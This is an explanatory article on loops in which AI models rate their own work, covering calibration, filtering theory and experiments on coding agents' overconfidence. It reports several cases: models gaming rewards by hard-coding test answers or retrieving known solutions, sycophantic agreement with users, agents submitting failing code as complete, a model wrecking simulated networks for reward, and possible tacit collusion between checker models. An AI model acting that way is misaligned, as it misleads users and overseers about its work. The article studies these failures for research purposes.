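# Performance-review loops for AI systems: asking a model how it did and using the answer to improve it

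## What a performance-review loop is

A performance-review loop is a cycle in which an AI system does a task, someone asks how it went, and the answer changes how the system behaves afterwards. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and which people use to answer questions, hold conversations and write software. People call a model an agent when it works through many steps on its own, such as opening files and running commands. The loop is named after the yearly office review and shares a familiar difficulty with it, which is that the one describing the work often also did it.

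*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) surveys several dozen of these loops and compares them to a visit to the doctor. A language model (the patient) produces output, a critic (the doctor) diagnoses what is wrong with it, and a refining step treats either the output or the model itself. In many of these systems, the same model is both patient and doctor.

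### The four choices

Whoever builds a loop has to settle whom to ask, what to ask, when to ask it and what to do with the answer.

The model can answer in the same conversation where it did the work, with all its earlier reasoning still in view. A fresh copy has the same weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's behaviour) but sees only what the designer passes to it, such as the task and the finished result. A user knows whether the result helped, but may not know whether it was correct. Human answers also take labour and arrive late, which is why much of the work that Pan and colleagues describe is meant to do without them.

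Researchers can ask a model for a score, a probability of success, a list of faults, or an account of its conduct, such as which steps it took, which rules it broke, and where it cut corners. A score or probability that a model gives its own work is a self-rating, and an account in words of what it did is a self-report. Self-ratings are easy to use in training but carry little information about what needs fixing, while a self-report can identify the fault. Researchers can also skip the question and estimate confidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that these probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence the model states when asked.

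In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked for a probability of success before an agent had written any code, when it was 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, and after it had finished. An early estimate can help someone decide whether to attempt the task, a midway estimate could justify stopping, and a final estimate can help them decide whether to accept the result.

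Someone then uses the model's answer. They can have the model revise the work immediately or store a note for later tasks. A note that a model writes about an earlier attempt to guide a later one is called a reflection. They can also change the model's weights, or send the answer to the developers as part of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls post-deployment monitoring, in which developers and governments gather user feedback and fix problems that turn up in real use. In *Position*, a paper on self-improving agents, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) mainly distinguish between changing the weights and changing everything around them, such as the instructions, tools and long-term memory. They add that in current systems people mostly decide in advance how these loops work, so a loop that worked for a weak model may stop working for a stronger one.

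### One patch, four uses

Kaddour and colleagues report a case that makes a good running example. The task came from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software repairs, and was to fix a search on Open Library, an online catalogue, that left a book identifier out of its results. An agent wrote a one-line patch (a proposed change to the code) that added the identifier to the list of fields the search fetches. The new line looked like the lines around it. A second agent, built on the same model, reviewed the patch without being able to run the tests and estimated an 85% chance that it was correct, but the patch failed.

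Suppose now that the model had given its own patch that 85%, and that the tests which the patch fails are hidden from it.

If the loop uses the answer to decide whether to revise, an answer of 85% probably means no revision. Kaddour and colleagues describe the likely workplace version of this rule, in which patches with low ratings go to a human reviewer and those with high ratings are accepted automatically. The broken patch then goes into the product without review, which is bad but involves only one patch.

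If the model writes a reflection instead, it might write, "To expose a new identifier, add it to the default list." On the next similar request, the agent retrieves the note and makes the same omission with more confidence. The error persists after the original task, although a person can still open the file and delete the line.

A loop that changes the weights usually does so by reinforcement learning, training that makes outputs with higher reward more likely. For example, a patch might get a reward of 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails. If the model's self-rating replaces the tests, the broken patch gets 0.85. Training then favours patches like it, along with whatever made it look convincing, and the problem can't be fixed by deleting a line. A quirk in the grader can also spread to later models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells OpenAI's account of a grading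 model, built to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, that happened to give higher scores to outputs mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained against it learned to mention them, their outputs were used to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning goblins excessively.

If the answer goes to developers, they may see an 85% only as part of a weekly average and conclude that the model is doing well. If they see it next to a failed test, they learn that the model can overrate its work. This is the only one of the four cases in which a wrong answer is useful.

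The wording of the question mattered too. Kaddour and colleagues asked another agent to look for problems in the same patch. It gave 25% and pointed out that a later function, which shapes the output, would still drop the identifier. A revision step could have used that finding.

### Checks, judges and ways of gaming them

The hidden tests in this example are an outcome check, meaning evidence of success that does not depend on the model's opinion. The known answer to an arithmetic problem is another. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, lists compilers and program execution among the outside tools that provide such checks. Outcome checks are the most reliable evidence the field has, but they can be wrong. Cacioli (2026) had to withdraw a result in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* because of a scoring error. Earlier versions of the paper reported that ranking the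 models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. But the automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers, because that model tended to put the right name inside a longer sentence. Correcting the scores weakened the pattern on one set of questions and eliminated it on the other.

Where no such check exists, developers often use a model judge, a language model that grades its own outputs or another model's. A model judge might read two summaries and pick the better one. The agent that gave the Open Library patch 85% was also a model judge. Judges cost little to run and can grade anything, including essays and advice that a test suite can't assess. They may also show self-preference, a tendency to choose their own output over others', or self-attribution bias, a tendency to rate the same work more favourably when the conversation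 presents it as their own.

Any measure used as a reward invites reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. The standard example is a program that returns hard-coded test answers instead of computing them. Reward hacking affects outcome checks as well as opinions. Rogero cites a June 2026 audit by Cursor, a maker of coding software, in which an auditor model examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out, though this figure deserves some caution because it relies on a model's judgment. A passed test is therefore better evidence than a confident rating, but it doesn't prove the skill the test was meant to measure.

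Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, as when a model endorses a user's wrong self-diagnosis because the user sounds sure of it. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), which gives this example, classifies sycophancy as a form of reward hacking. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's preferences between answers, commonly through a reward model that learns to predict them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how such reward models come to score an answer higher when it mirrors the user's view. A loop that feeds user ratings into training can teach a model to flatter in the same way. One proposed remedy is the confession, a self-report that the developer requests after the answer and rewards only for its honesty.

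### Ten tasks, three raters

A rating can be good in two largely unrelated ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual success rates, so a model that says 75% on many questions should get 75% of them right. Discrimination is how well the ratings separate successes from failures. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, which *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries a higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

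Take ten coding tasks, of which seven pass their hidden tests and three fail, and three raters. The numbers are invented.

| Tasks | Outcome | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | pass | 70% | 95% | 80% |
| 5–7 | pass | 70% | 95% | 60% |
| 8 | fail | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| 9–10 | fail | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Average rating | | 70% | 93.5% | 70% |
| AUROC | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

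Rater A is perfectly calibrated because it gives every task a 70% chance of passing, and 70% of them pass. But its ratings are useless for deciding which three patches to look at again. Cacioli makes the same point with a model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time.

By contrast, Rater B rated every success higher than every failure, so its order is perfect, but it gave 90% to three tasks that all failed. A user who took those 90% ratings at face value would be badly misled. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) uses a more extreme example, with ratings of 100% for right answers and 99% for wrong ones.

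Rater C shows that even varied and well-calibrated ratings may not be very informative. Four of the five tasks it rated at 80% passed, as did three of the five it rated at 60%. Pairing each of the seven successes with each of the three failures makes 21 pairs. The success has the higher rating in 8 pairs, the failure has the higher rating in 3, and the other 10 are ties, which count half. That gives (8 + 5) / 21, or about 0.62.

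The two faults need different repairs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that rescaling can often fix calibration, whereas better discrimination typically requires changes to the model or its training. Anyone with a record of past outcomes could learn to read B's 95% as a pass and its 90% as a fail. Rescaling can't separate A's passes from its fails, because A's ratings are all the same number. Choosing which patches to revise therefore requires discrimination, but calibration is enough to estimate how many will fail this month.

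AUROC has its own weakness as a way to compare models. Servajean and Servajean point out that a model that is better at the task has more information to use when rating itself, so a higher score may reflect skill at the task rather than at self-assessment. They prefer meta-d′, a measure from psychology that accounts for this. Meta-d′ suits questions with two possible answers, but Cacioli argues that it fails for open-ended ones.

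These properties can also shift once a loop starts changing the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training on human feedback worsened the calibration of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, possibly because reward models give higher scores to answers that sound confident.

### A true answer and a useful one

Whether the answer is true and whether acting on it helps are separate questions, and the evidence often settles only one. A model may correctly estimate that its patch has a 30% chance of working without being able to identify what to change. A reviewer may also report a bug that does not exist, and the resulting rewrite may happen to pass its tests.

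*Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) gives a clear example of the loop being useful. Nine models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then retried the ones they had missed with various kinds of help. All nine improved their scores even when they were told only that their first answer was wrong. Renze and Guven suggest that the models may have taken more care or moved on to their second most likely choice.

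The experiment is good evidence that a model can use a correct verdict on its answers, but not that it can produce one. An answer key told the models which answers were wrong, and they retried only those questions, so a second attempt could gain a point but never lose one. In a loop without an answer key, the model must decide for itself which answers to reopen, and it will reopen some that were right.

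### What kinds of evidence there are

Theory can show under what conditions a loop could improve a model, for example that the model must be better at judging answers than at producing them, but not whether a particular product meets those conditions.

Controlled experiments check outcomes and can vary one thing at a time. Kaddour and colleagues used the same model to write patches and to rate them, so that differences between ratings before, during and after the work would reflect what the rater could see and not how capable it was. They found marked overconfidence throughout. But they had 100 tasks, with only 22 successes for one of the models, and the ways of asking did not differ by a statistically significant amount in how well they separated successes from failures. Experiments also cluster where checking is easy, mostly in code and questions with known answers. There is some reason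 to worry about other kinds of work, since *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found that a supervising agent's stated confidence was nearly uninformative in data analysis.

Deployed products have users with real purposes, which no benchmark can reproduce. But they usually lack a check on whether the work succeeded, so a rise in approval may mean that the work is better or that it is more agreeable. Case reports, in which a developer asks a model what went wrong and changes something in response, can show that a loop is possible and suggest what to test. But when the next attempt goes better, the developer can rarely compare it with a run that had no review.

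## Theory: when a model's own grades can improve it

When a model rates its own answers and then trains on the ones it rated highly, no new facts enter the loop. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that reworking data can't add information about the world to it. Any improvement must therefore come from something the model already had but seldom used. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, treat this as a computational gain, in which the loop reduces the computation needed to get a better answer that the model already contains.

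### Checking and producing

The usual explanation is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Solving a sudoku takes search, while checking a finished grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish computational gaps like the sudoku one from factual gaps (recognising a name you couldn't recall) and aesthetic gaps (seeing that a paragraph is good without being able to write it). Complexity theory supports only the computational kind.

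Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the gap by sampling 128 answers per question, having the same model rate each one, and comparing the accuracy of the highly rated answers with the accuracy of all of them. On 288 small sudoku puzzles, the largest model in the Qwen-2 family (open models from Alibaba) got 8.8% of its answers right on average, compared with about 26% of those it rated highly. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. So even when answers are easy to check in principle, a model's ratings help only if the model can check them.

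On trivia questions, no Qwen-2 model gained as much as one percentage point, although the largest answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model which never learned a fact can't recognise it either. But when Davidson and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with more training. The two results may be compatible if there were few trivia facts that the Qwen-2 models could recognise but not yet produce. The tests also differ, because Song and colleagues had each model judge its own wrong guesses, which are presumably the ones it finds most plausible.

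Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then gave the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct, so a self-check would let the outdated answer through.

### What one round of filtering does

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p. Its self-rating passes a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Out of all its answers, a share pt is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes. The share of the kept pool that is correct is therefore

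pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a model grades 1,000 answers, of which 300 are correct (p = 0.30) and 700 are wrong, and it passes 90% of the correct ones.

| Wrong answers passed (f) | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Kept pool correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 270 | 490 | 36% |
| 0.20 | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| 0.90 | 270 | 630 | 30% |

In the last row, t = f, so filtering throws away a tenth of the answers at random and doesn't improve the pool. If f is higher than t, filtering makes the pool worse.

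This is because filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f. If the starting odds are 3 to 7, a t/f of 4.5 raises them to about 1.9 to 1, or 66%. Passing nearly every correct answer therefore helps little if the model also passes most wrong ones. Calibration doesn't appear in the formula. Rater A is perfectly calibrated, but it has t = f because any cutoff passes all of its answers or none.

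Asking the model to rate each answer several times doesn't always help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which uses the same formula as a ceiling on precision, shows that majority voting raises the ceiling only if it multiplies the rate of false passes by a smaller factor than the rate of true passes. If the model in the example above votes three times independently, the kept pool improves from 66% to 80% correct when f = 0.20. When f = 0.70, it slips from 36% to 35%, because majority voting passes even more wrong answers. Requiring all three votes to be passes would instead raise the share correct to 48%. One model's votes on the same answer aren't independent, so actual results could be better or worse. Song and colleagues found that requiring an answer to pass several different kinds of check usually helped. For the largest Qwen-2 model on school mathematics, the best single check gained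 2.5 points and all three together gained 3.7.

The formula also treats t and f as fixed, but they depend on which model is answering. Song and colleagues paired different models as answerer and checker and found that the gain shrank as the answerer became more capable, because its remaining mistakes were harder to spot.

### The guarantees for repeated self-rewarding

A model can also improve without being asked for a rating. It assigns a probability to every answer it might give, and training can reward the answers that are already most probable. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening. In their analysis, one round of reinforcement learning with this reward raises each probability to a power and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The power depends on how strongly the training penalises movement away from the current model. If the power is 2 and three possible answers start at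 40%, 35% and 25%, the leading answer rises to 46%, 58% and 73% over three rounds, whether it is right or wrong.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for repeating this process. In each round, the current model generates n pairs of answers. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability the current model assigns to it. The update favours the more probable answer in each pair while keeping the new model close to the old one. The new model then supplies the rewards for the next round.

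The theory assumes that the class of models being trained contains the ideal result of each update. It also assumes that, on every prompt and in every round, the model's top answer has a probability of at least c and a log probability at least γ higher than the runner-up's. The results depend on the starting model through κ₀, the average across prompts of 1 divided by the probability of its top answer. For example, a model that gives its top answer a probability of 1% on every prompt has a κ₀ of 100.

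Fu and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if, after T rounds, the model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the failure rate is at most

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

The bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, n, as ordinary statistical error does. The term with κ₀ also shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, by a factor of about 3.3 per round when n = 10,000 and c = 0.01. The paper also shows that a single round can fail badly in the worst case if κ₀ is about as large as n, and concludes that iterating overcomes a poor starting model.

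That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the minimum c covers the starting model too. κ₀ therefore can't exceed 1/c, and the term that vanishes was never larger than the 1/√c term that remains. With κ₀ = 100 and c = 0.01, the bracket falls from 20 after one round to 10 after many. More rounds can at most halve the bound, and they can't fix the small c that a hesitant starting model also causes. Long answers make this worse. If a model gives its top choice 90% probability at each of 100 steps, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, and n must be at least of that order before the bound is informative.

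More importantly, the theorem is about how confident the model is, not whether it is correct, so a model that ends up giving 99% probability to a wrong answer counts as a success.

Whether sharpening helps in practice therefore depends on whether the most probable answers tend to be right. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This often beat the standard method of choosing the most likely next word at each step. In mathematics, one model's correct answers were noticeably more probable than its wrong ones. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a similar advantage on three test sets from taking a model's most frequent answer.

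### Does this carry over to a grade in words?

Fu and colleagues set out to explain self-rewarding language models, but the 2024 system that introduced the approach had the model judge its own answers. Most performance-review loops also ask the model for a score or a verdict. Huang and colleagues list model judges among the possible self-rewards, although they prove theorems only for log-probability.

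Huang and colleagues prove that any sharpening method that works by sampling needs, in the worst case, more samples the rarer the model's best answer is. They note that this limit applies to self-rewards in general.

The positive guarantee doesn't carry over to written scores. A log-probability comes from the same distribution that the training changes, so making an answer more probable raises its reward in the next round, which drives the concentration. A written score comes from a separate request, so training the model to give an answer more often may leave its score for that answer unchanged, or change it unpredictably. Written scores also tie. When Song and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. If two answers share the top score, the margin γ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

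A result from Song and colleagues suits grades in words better. If, for every question, the weight a rating gives an answer correlates positively with the answer's true quality, then filtering must improve the pool. The newly trained model keeps that gain if it reproduces the filtered pool closely enough. For a pass-or-fail verdict, the correlation condition is that t is greater than f. Nothing guarantees that it holds, so someone has to measure it for each model and kind of task.

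On school mathematics, Song and colleagues found that it mostly failed for very small models and held for medium and large ones that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Using the probability of the word "Correct" as the grade was less reliable and failed for some medium-sized models. This is a little surprising, since Steyvers and Peters found internal probabilities to be the better guide, but the written reasoning may explain the difference. A grade in words can therefore support a gain, but the evidence for this comes from experiments, not from the theorem.

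### Filtering once and training on the grade

Filtering once doesn't change the model, so the wrong answers in the pool are its ordinary mistakes, and f is the average rate at which the grader passes them. Training makes the mistakes that the grader catches rarer and those it misses more common, so f rises even if the grader stays the same.

In the earlier case, with p = 0.30, t = 0.90 and f = 0.20, 70 of every 100 answers are wrong. If 56 of those contain errors the grader always catches and 14 contain a kind it always misses, f still averages 0.20, and the first filter still keeps 27 correct answers and 14 wrong ones, or 66% correct. But if the model is then trained to reproduce that pool and the same grader filters its new answers, all the remaining errors are of the kind the grader misses, so f rises to 1.00, above t. The grader now passes every wrong answer but still rejects 10% of the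 correct ones, so the share of correct answers falls to 63% in the second pool, 61% in the third and 43% by the tenth. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see it rise from 41% in the first round to 93% in the second and keep climbing.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the general rule for reinforcement learning with a noisy grader. The share of wrong answers falls toward zero if t is greater than f, drifts if the two are equal, and grows until wrong answers take over if f is greater. In the invented example, training moves the model from the case where t is greater to the case where f is greater.

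Stricter selection has a similar effect. Song and colleagues ran knockout tournaments in which a model repeatedly chose the better of two of its own answers. The gain per round generally fell, which they attribute to answers that survived because of the checker's errors. These errors matter most on hard questions. With t = 0.90 and f = 0.20, if the model gets a question right 2% of the time, only about 8% of the kept answers are correct. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), experts re-marked answers that an automatic checker had accepted. The more attempts a question had needed before one passed, the more often the pass was a mistake.

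This deterioration isn't inevitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered experiment, trained models against weak test suites that still separated right from wrong on average. Rewarded errors did not take over, but close to half of the reward that leaked to wrong answers went to real bugs. This reward was concentrated in tasks that could be identified beforehand, a pattern hidden by the overall average. The graders were also tests that stayed the same during training, whereas when a model grades itself, each update can change the grader too.

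Repeating the loop has limited benefit even when nothing goes badly wrong. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gain from self-rating fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models of every size tested. The models' first answers improved, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right went down. This fits the idea that the loop concentrates a model's output on answers it already tends to give, and rare correct answers get lost.

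### A signal from outside the model

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survival is the Only Reward* that a closed loop of this kind cannot keep improving a model. A model trained on text judges an answer by how well it fits learned patterns, and a false answer can fit them well. They conclude that whatever selects the training data must be outside the model, depend on what the model did, and be hard for the model to manipulate. They reject using a second model as a checker because they expect the two to start cooperating tacitly, so that both score well without the work improving.

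*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) makes the related but more careful argument that if one family of models supplies the answers, the target and the verdict, a rising score may only mean that the models increasingly agree with one another. The outside evidence needed to correct them can come from experiments, proof checkers or programs that either run or fail, as well as from people. It need not make up a fixed share of the training data, because even a shrinking share can add up to unlimited correction over time.

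Dodgson and colleagues demonstrated their approach with a small system. A model wrote code to free up storage space in simulated computer networks, and they trained it on the attempts that produced a net gain. In separate tests, the space gained per run rose from about 5 gigabytes to 18 after one round of training, and to about 26 by the thirteenth version, though much of the later change was within the margin of error. This is good evidence that training on real outcomes can improve a model, but it isn't evidence against self-rating, because the three lines of models they compared all used the same outside signal and differed in which past data they trained on.

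They also claim that their design makes it impossible to optimise a proxy, but that is true only if free storage is the actual goal. The model sometimes damaged the simulated network until it was unusable, which most computer owners would call reward hacking. An outside signal can stop a model from grading its own work, but people still have to choose one that measures the right thing.

Fu and colleagues' claims are partly compatible with those of Dodgson and colleagues. A model can become steadily more confident in its top answers, as Fu and colleagues' theorem shows, without having any reliable way to tell whether those answers are true, as Dodgson and colleagues say. But Fu and colleagues also present iteration as a safeguard for flawed models that might otherwise amplify their own biases. The two sides conflict on this point, and the theorem doesn't support the safeguard claim, because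 iteration amplifies a wrong top answer exactly as it amplifies a right one.

Dodgson and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they write that a self-training model has no internal way to tell good data from bad. Song and colleagues found models whose ratings separated their right answers from their wrong ones, which is enough for a gain. The weaker claim that such gains run out fits the evidence much better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a 2026 review, takes a similar view. It ranks program execution and proofs as the signals that let a loop go furthest, followed by learned judges and then a model's internal signals, and it treats collapse as the default that designers have to work against.

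Liu and van der Schaar raise a different objection, that people fix these loops in advance. They want agents that assess their own abilities, choose what to practise and how, and revise the method when it stops working. One of their examples is STaR, a 2022 method that trains a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to a known correct answer. People choose the problems, the training method and the measure of success, and the model never assesses whether any of these suits it. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, sets its own next task and keeps a library of skills it has learned. It did better than versions that followed a curriculum written by experts, though its way of learning stayed fixed. Liu and van der Schaar draw on only a few such cases and say that systematic studies are still needed.

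Whether an agent chooses what to practise is mostly a separate question from how its work is judged. An agent could do so and still rely on hidden tests to check whether it succeeded. Liu and van der Schaar don't want a fully closed loop either. They warn that an agent in sole charge of its own learning could get stuck or drift away from what people want, and they favour sharing control, for example by letting people set the goals and limits. Their proposal conflicts with that of Dodgson and colleagues only on qualities that have no outcome check, such as creativity or emotional intelligence, which Liu and van der Schaar would let a language model judge.

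## Experiments on how accurately models rate their own work

In the basic self-rating experiment, a model attempts a set of tasks, and researchers ask it how likely each attempt is to succeed, then check which ones did.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. For open-ended questions, they had a model propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. This also worked fairly well, and better when the model was first shown several of its other attempts. The researchers then trained models to predict whether they knew an answer before proposing one. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

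Those tasks mostly had short answers. An agent repairing software makes dozens of decisions, and any of them can sink the result.

### Before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempt 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The average repair in these tasks changes 107 lines across about four files. The rater was a separate agent running the same model, which could read files and search the project's history but couldn't edit anything or run code.

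The table gives the average predicted success at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
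| After, asked if correct | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After, asked to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Every model's average rating after finishing the work was more than twice its actual success rate. The models also overrated failures more often than they underrated successes. Across all models and methods, 62% of the ratings on failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the ratings on successful tasks were below 30%.

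The models' ratings predicted success no better than a fixed answer that gave every patch the model's average success rate. This held for all three models and for every way of asking, before or after the work. Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Answering 35% for every GPT-5.2-Codex patch would have scored 0.23, while the model's own ratings after the work scored 0.40. The fixed answer requires knowing the average success rate, which a developer can calculate from a record of past outcomes.

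The ratings were also poor at separating successes from failures. For all three models, the AUROC was slightly higher for ratings made before the work than for later ratings of whether the patch was correct, even though the later rater had more information. In one case, the agent that saw only the task gave a 45% chance of success and noted that the repair depended on an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. The agent that saw the finished patch found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. This may be right, but the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, so the data don't establish that either rating beats chance.

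By the three-quarter mark of the work, GPT-5.2-Codex's average confidence had fallen to 47%, much closer to its actual success rate, but confidence fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. For Claude Opus 4.5, it fell on 97% of tasks, and slightly further on the ones that succeeded. A rule that stopped the work whenever confidence dropped would have discarded good patches about as readily as bad ones. Gemini 3 Pro is a possible exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

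### Asking for bugs instead of confirmation

Telling the rater to look for bugs before giving a probability lowered the average rating by up to 15 points and slightly more than doubled the cost per patch. The resulting ratings were better calibrated than those from any other question asked before or after the work. The instruction also led the rater to the actual fault in the Open Library patch.

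A lower average rating may mean that the rater found faults in the bad patches, or only that it lowered its ratings of all patches, which improves calibration but not discrimination. To distinguish these, Kaddour and colleagues compared the drop in ratings for patches that passed with the drop for patches that failed.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the ratings fell by 11 points on passing patches and 12 on failing ones. A developer could get nearly the same result by subtracting about 12 from every rating. Fitting a standard rescaling curve to the ordinary ratings cut the average gap between stated and actual success rates to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding question. But because the ratings barely distinguish passing patches from failing ones, the curve mostly moves every rating towards 35%, which makes them similar to Rater A's.

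The other two models showed signs of a real gain, since their ratings fell more on failing patches than on passing ones. Gemini 3 Pro's ratings fell by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on passing ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 16 and 8. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant for either model. The bug-finding question takes little enough effort to be worth trying, but developers should test it on each model and look at passing and failing work separately.

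A second opinion from another company's model would not have solved the problem. Before starting work, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were right. When asked to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

These are not quite self-ratings, because the rater hadn't done the work. An agent rating its own patch in the same conversation would know more about the work, but could also have self-attribution bias.

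### Asking the agent that is doing the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. After every tool call, such as opening a file or running a command, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. It gave a final estimate after submitting its solution.

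All ten models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination, or how well their confidence separated successes from failures, improved early in a task and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve, which at first set those tasks apart, but it gradually rose on the others too. Several Sonnet models recovered some discrimination when asked to reflect on the submitted answer. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first step. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than the rest.

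Kaddour and colleagues saw the opposite drift, with confidence falling during the work. Their rater was an outsider instructed to look for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues' models judged their own progress. Self-attribution bias would fit this pattern, but the two experiments also used different models, tasks and wording, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

In a simpler experiment, Barkan and colleagues looked for trends across model families by having Llama, GPT and Claude models predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Again, every model was overconfident, and most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and the ability to distinguish the tasks seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.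 However, most Claude models had a lower AUROC, which measures that ability, than several of the Llama and GPT models. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that programs better will also judge itself more accurately.

### Models from later in 2026

Newer models complete much more work, but their judgement of when it is finished remains unreliable. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests on real software projects. Each request started from whatever code the previous one had left. Unlike Kaddour and colleagues' raters, the agents could run code and write their own tests. They submitted when they judged a request complete, so submitting was a kind of self-rating, though the only possible rating was "complete".

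Hidden tests then checked each submission. Opus 5.5 did best, with 84% of its requests passing when submitted, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 75% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 66%. The agents submitted the remaining requests as finished, but the code failed the tests. Some of these failures came from earlier mistakes in the chain, since requests that built on broken code failed about twice as often. Some may also reflect unclear requests, because a model wrote the specifications from tests that the agents never saw. Cuadron and Gupta had three families of models check the specifications, but before the last round of revisions, two models attempting them separately solved only 78% between them. The agents' own tests did little to reduce the chance of submitting code that failed.

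In a separate test, five models, including GPT-6 Astra, reviewed finished implementations without being told who had written them. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time. If half of the implementations were correct, t exceeded f in the filtering formula by only 6 points, so filtering by these verdicts would barely improve a pool of code.

Models are also too optimistic when they predict their success before starting work. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks using only the task descriptions. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their predictions on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

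### Quiz subjects and unreliable users

That last detail suggests that a model's ratings vary less than task difficulty does. If so, a model should overrate itself on hard tasks and underrate itself on easy ones, and there is some evidence that it does.

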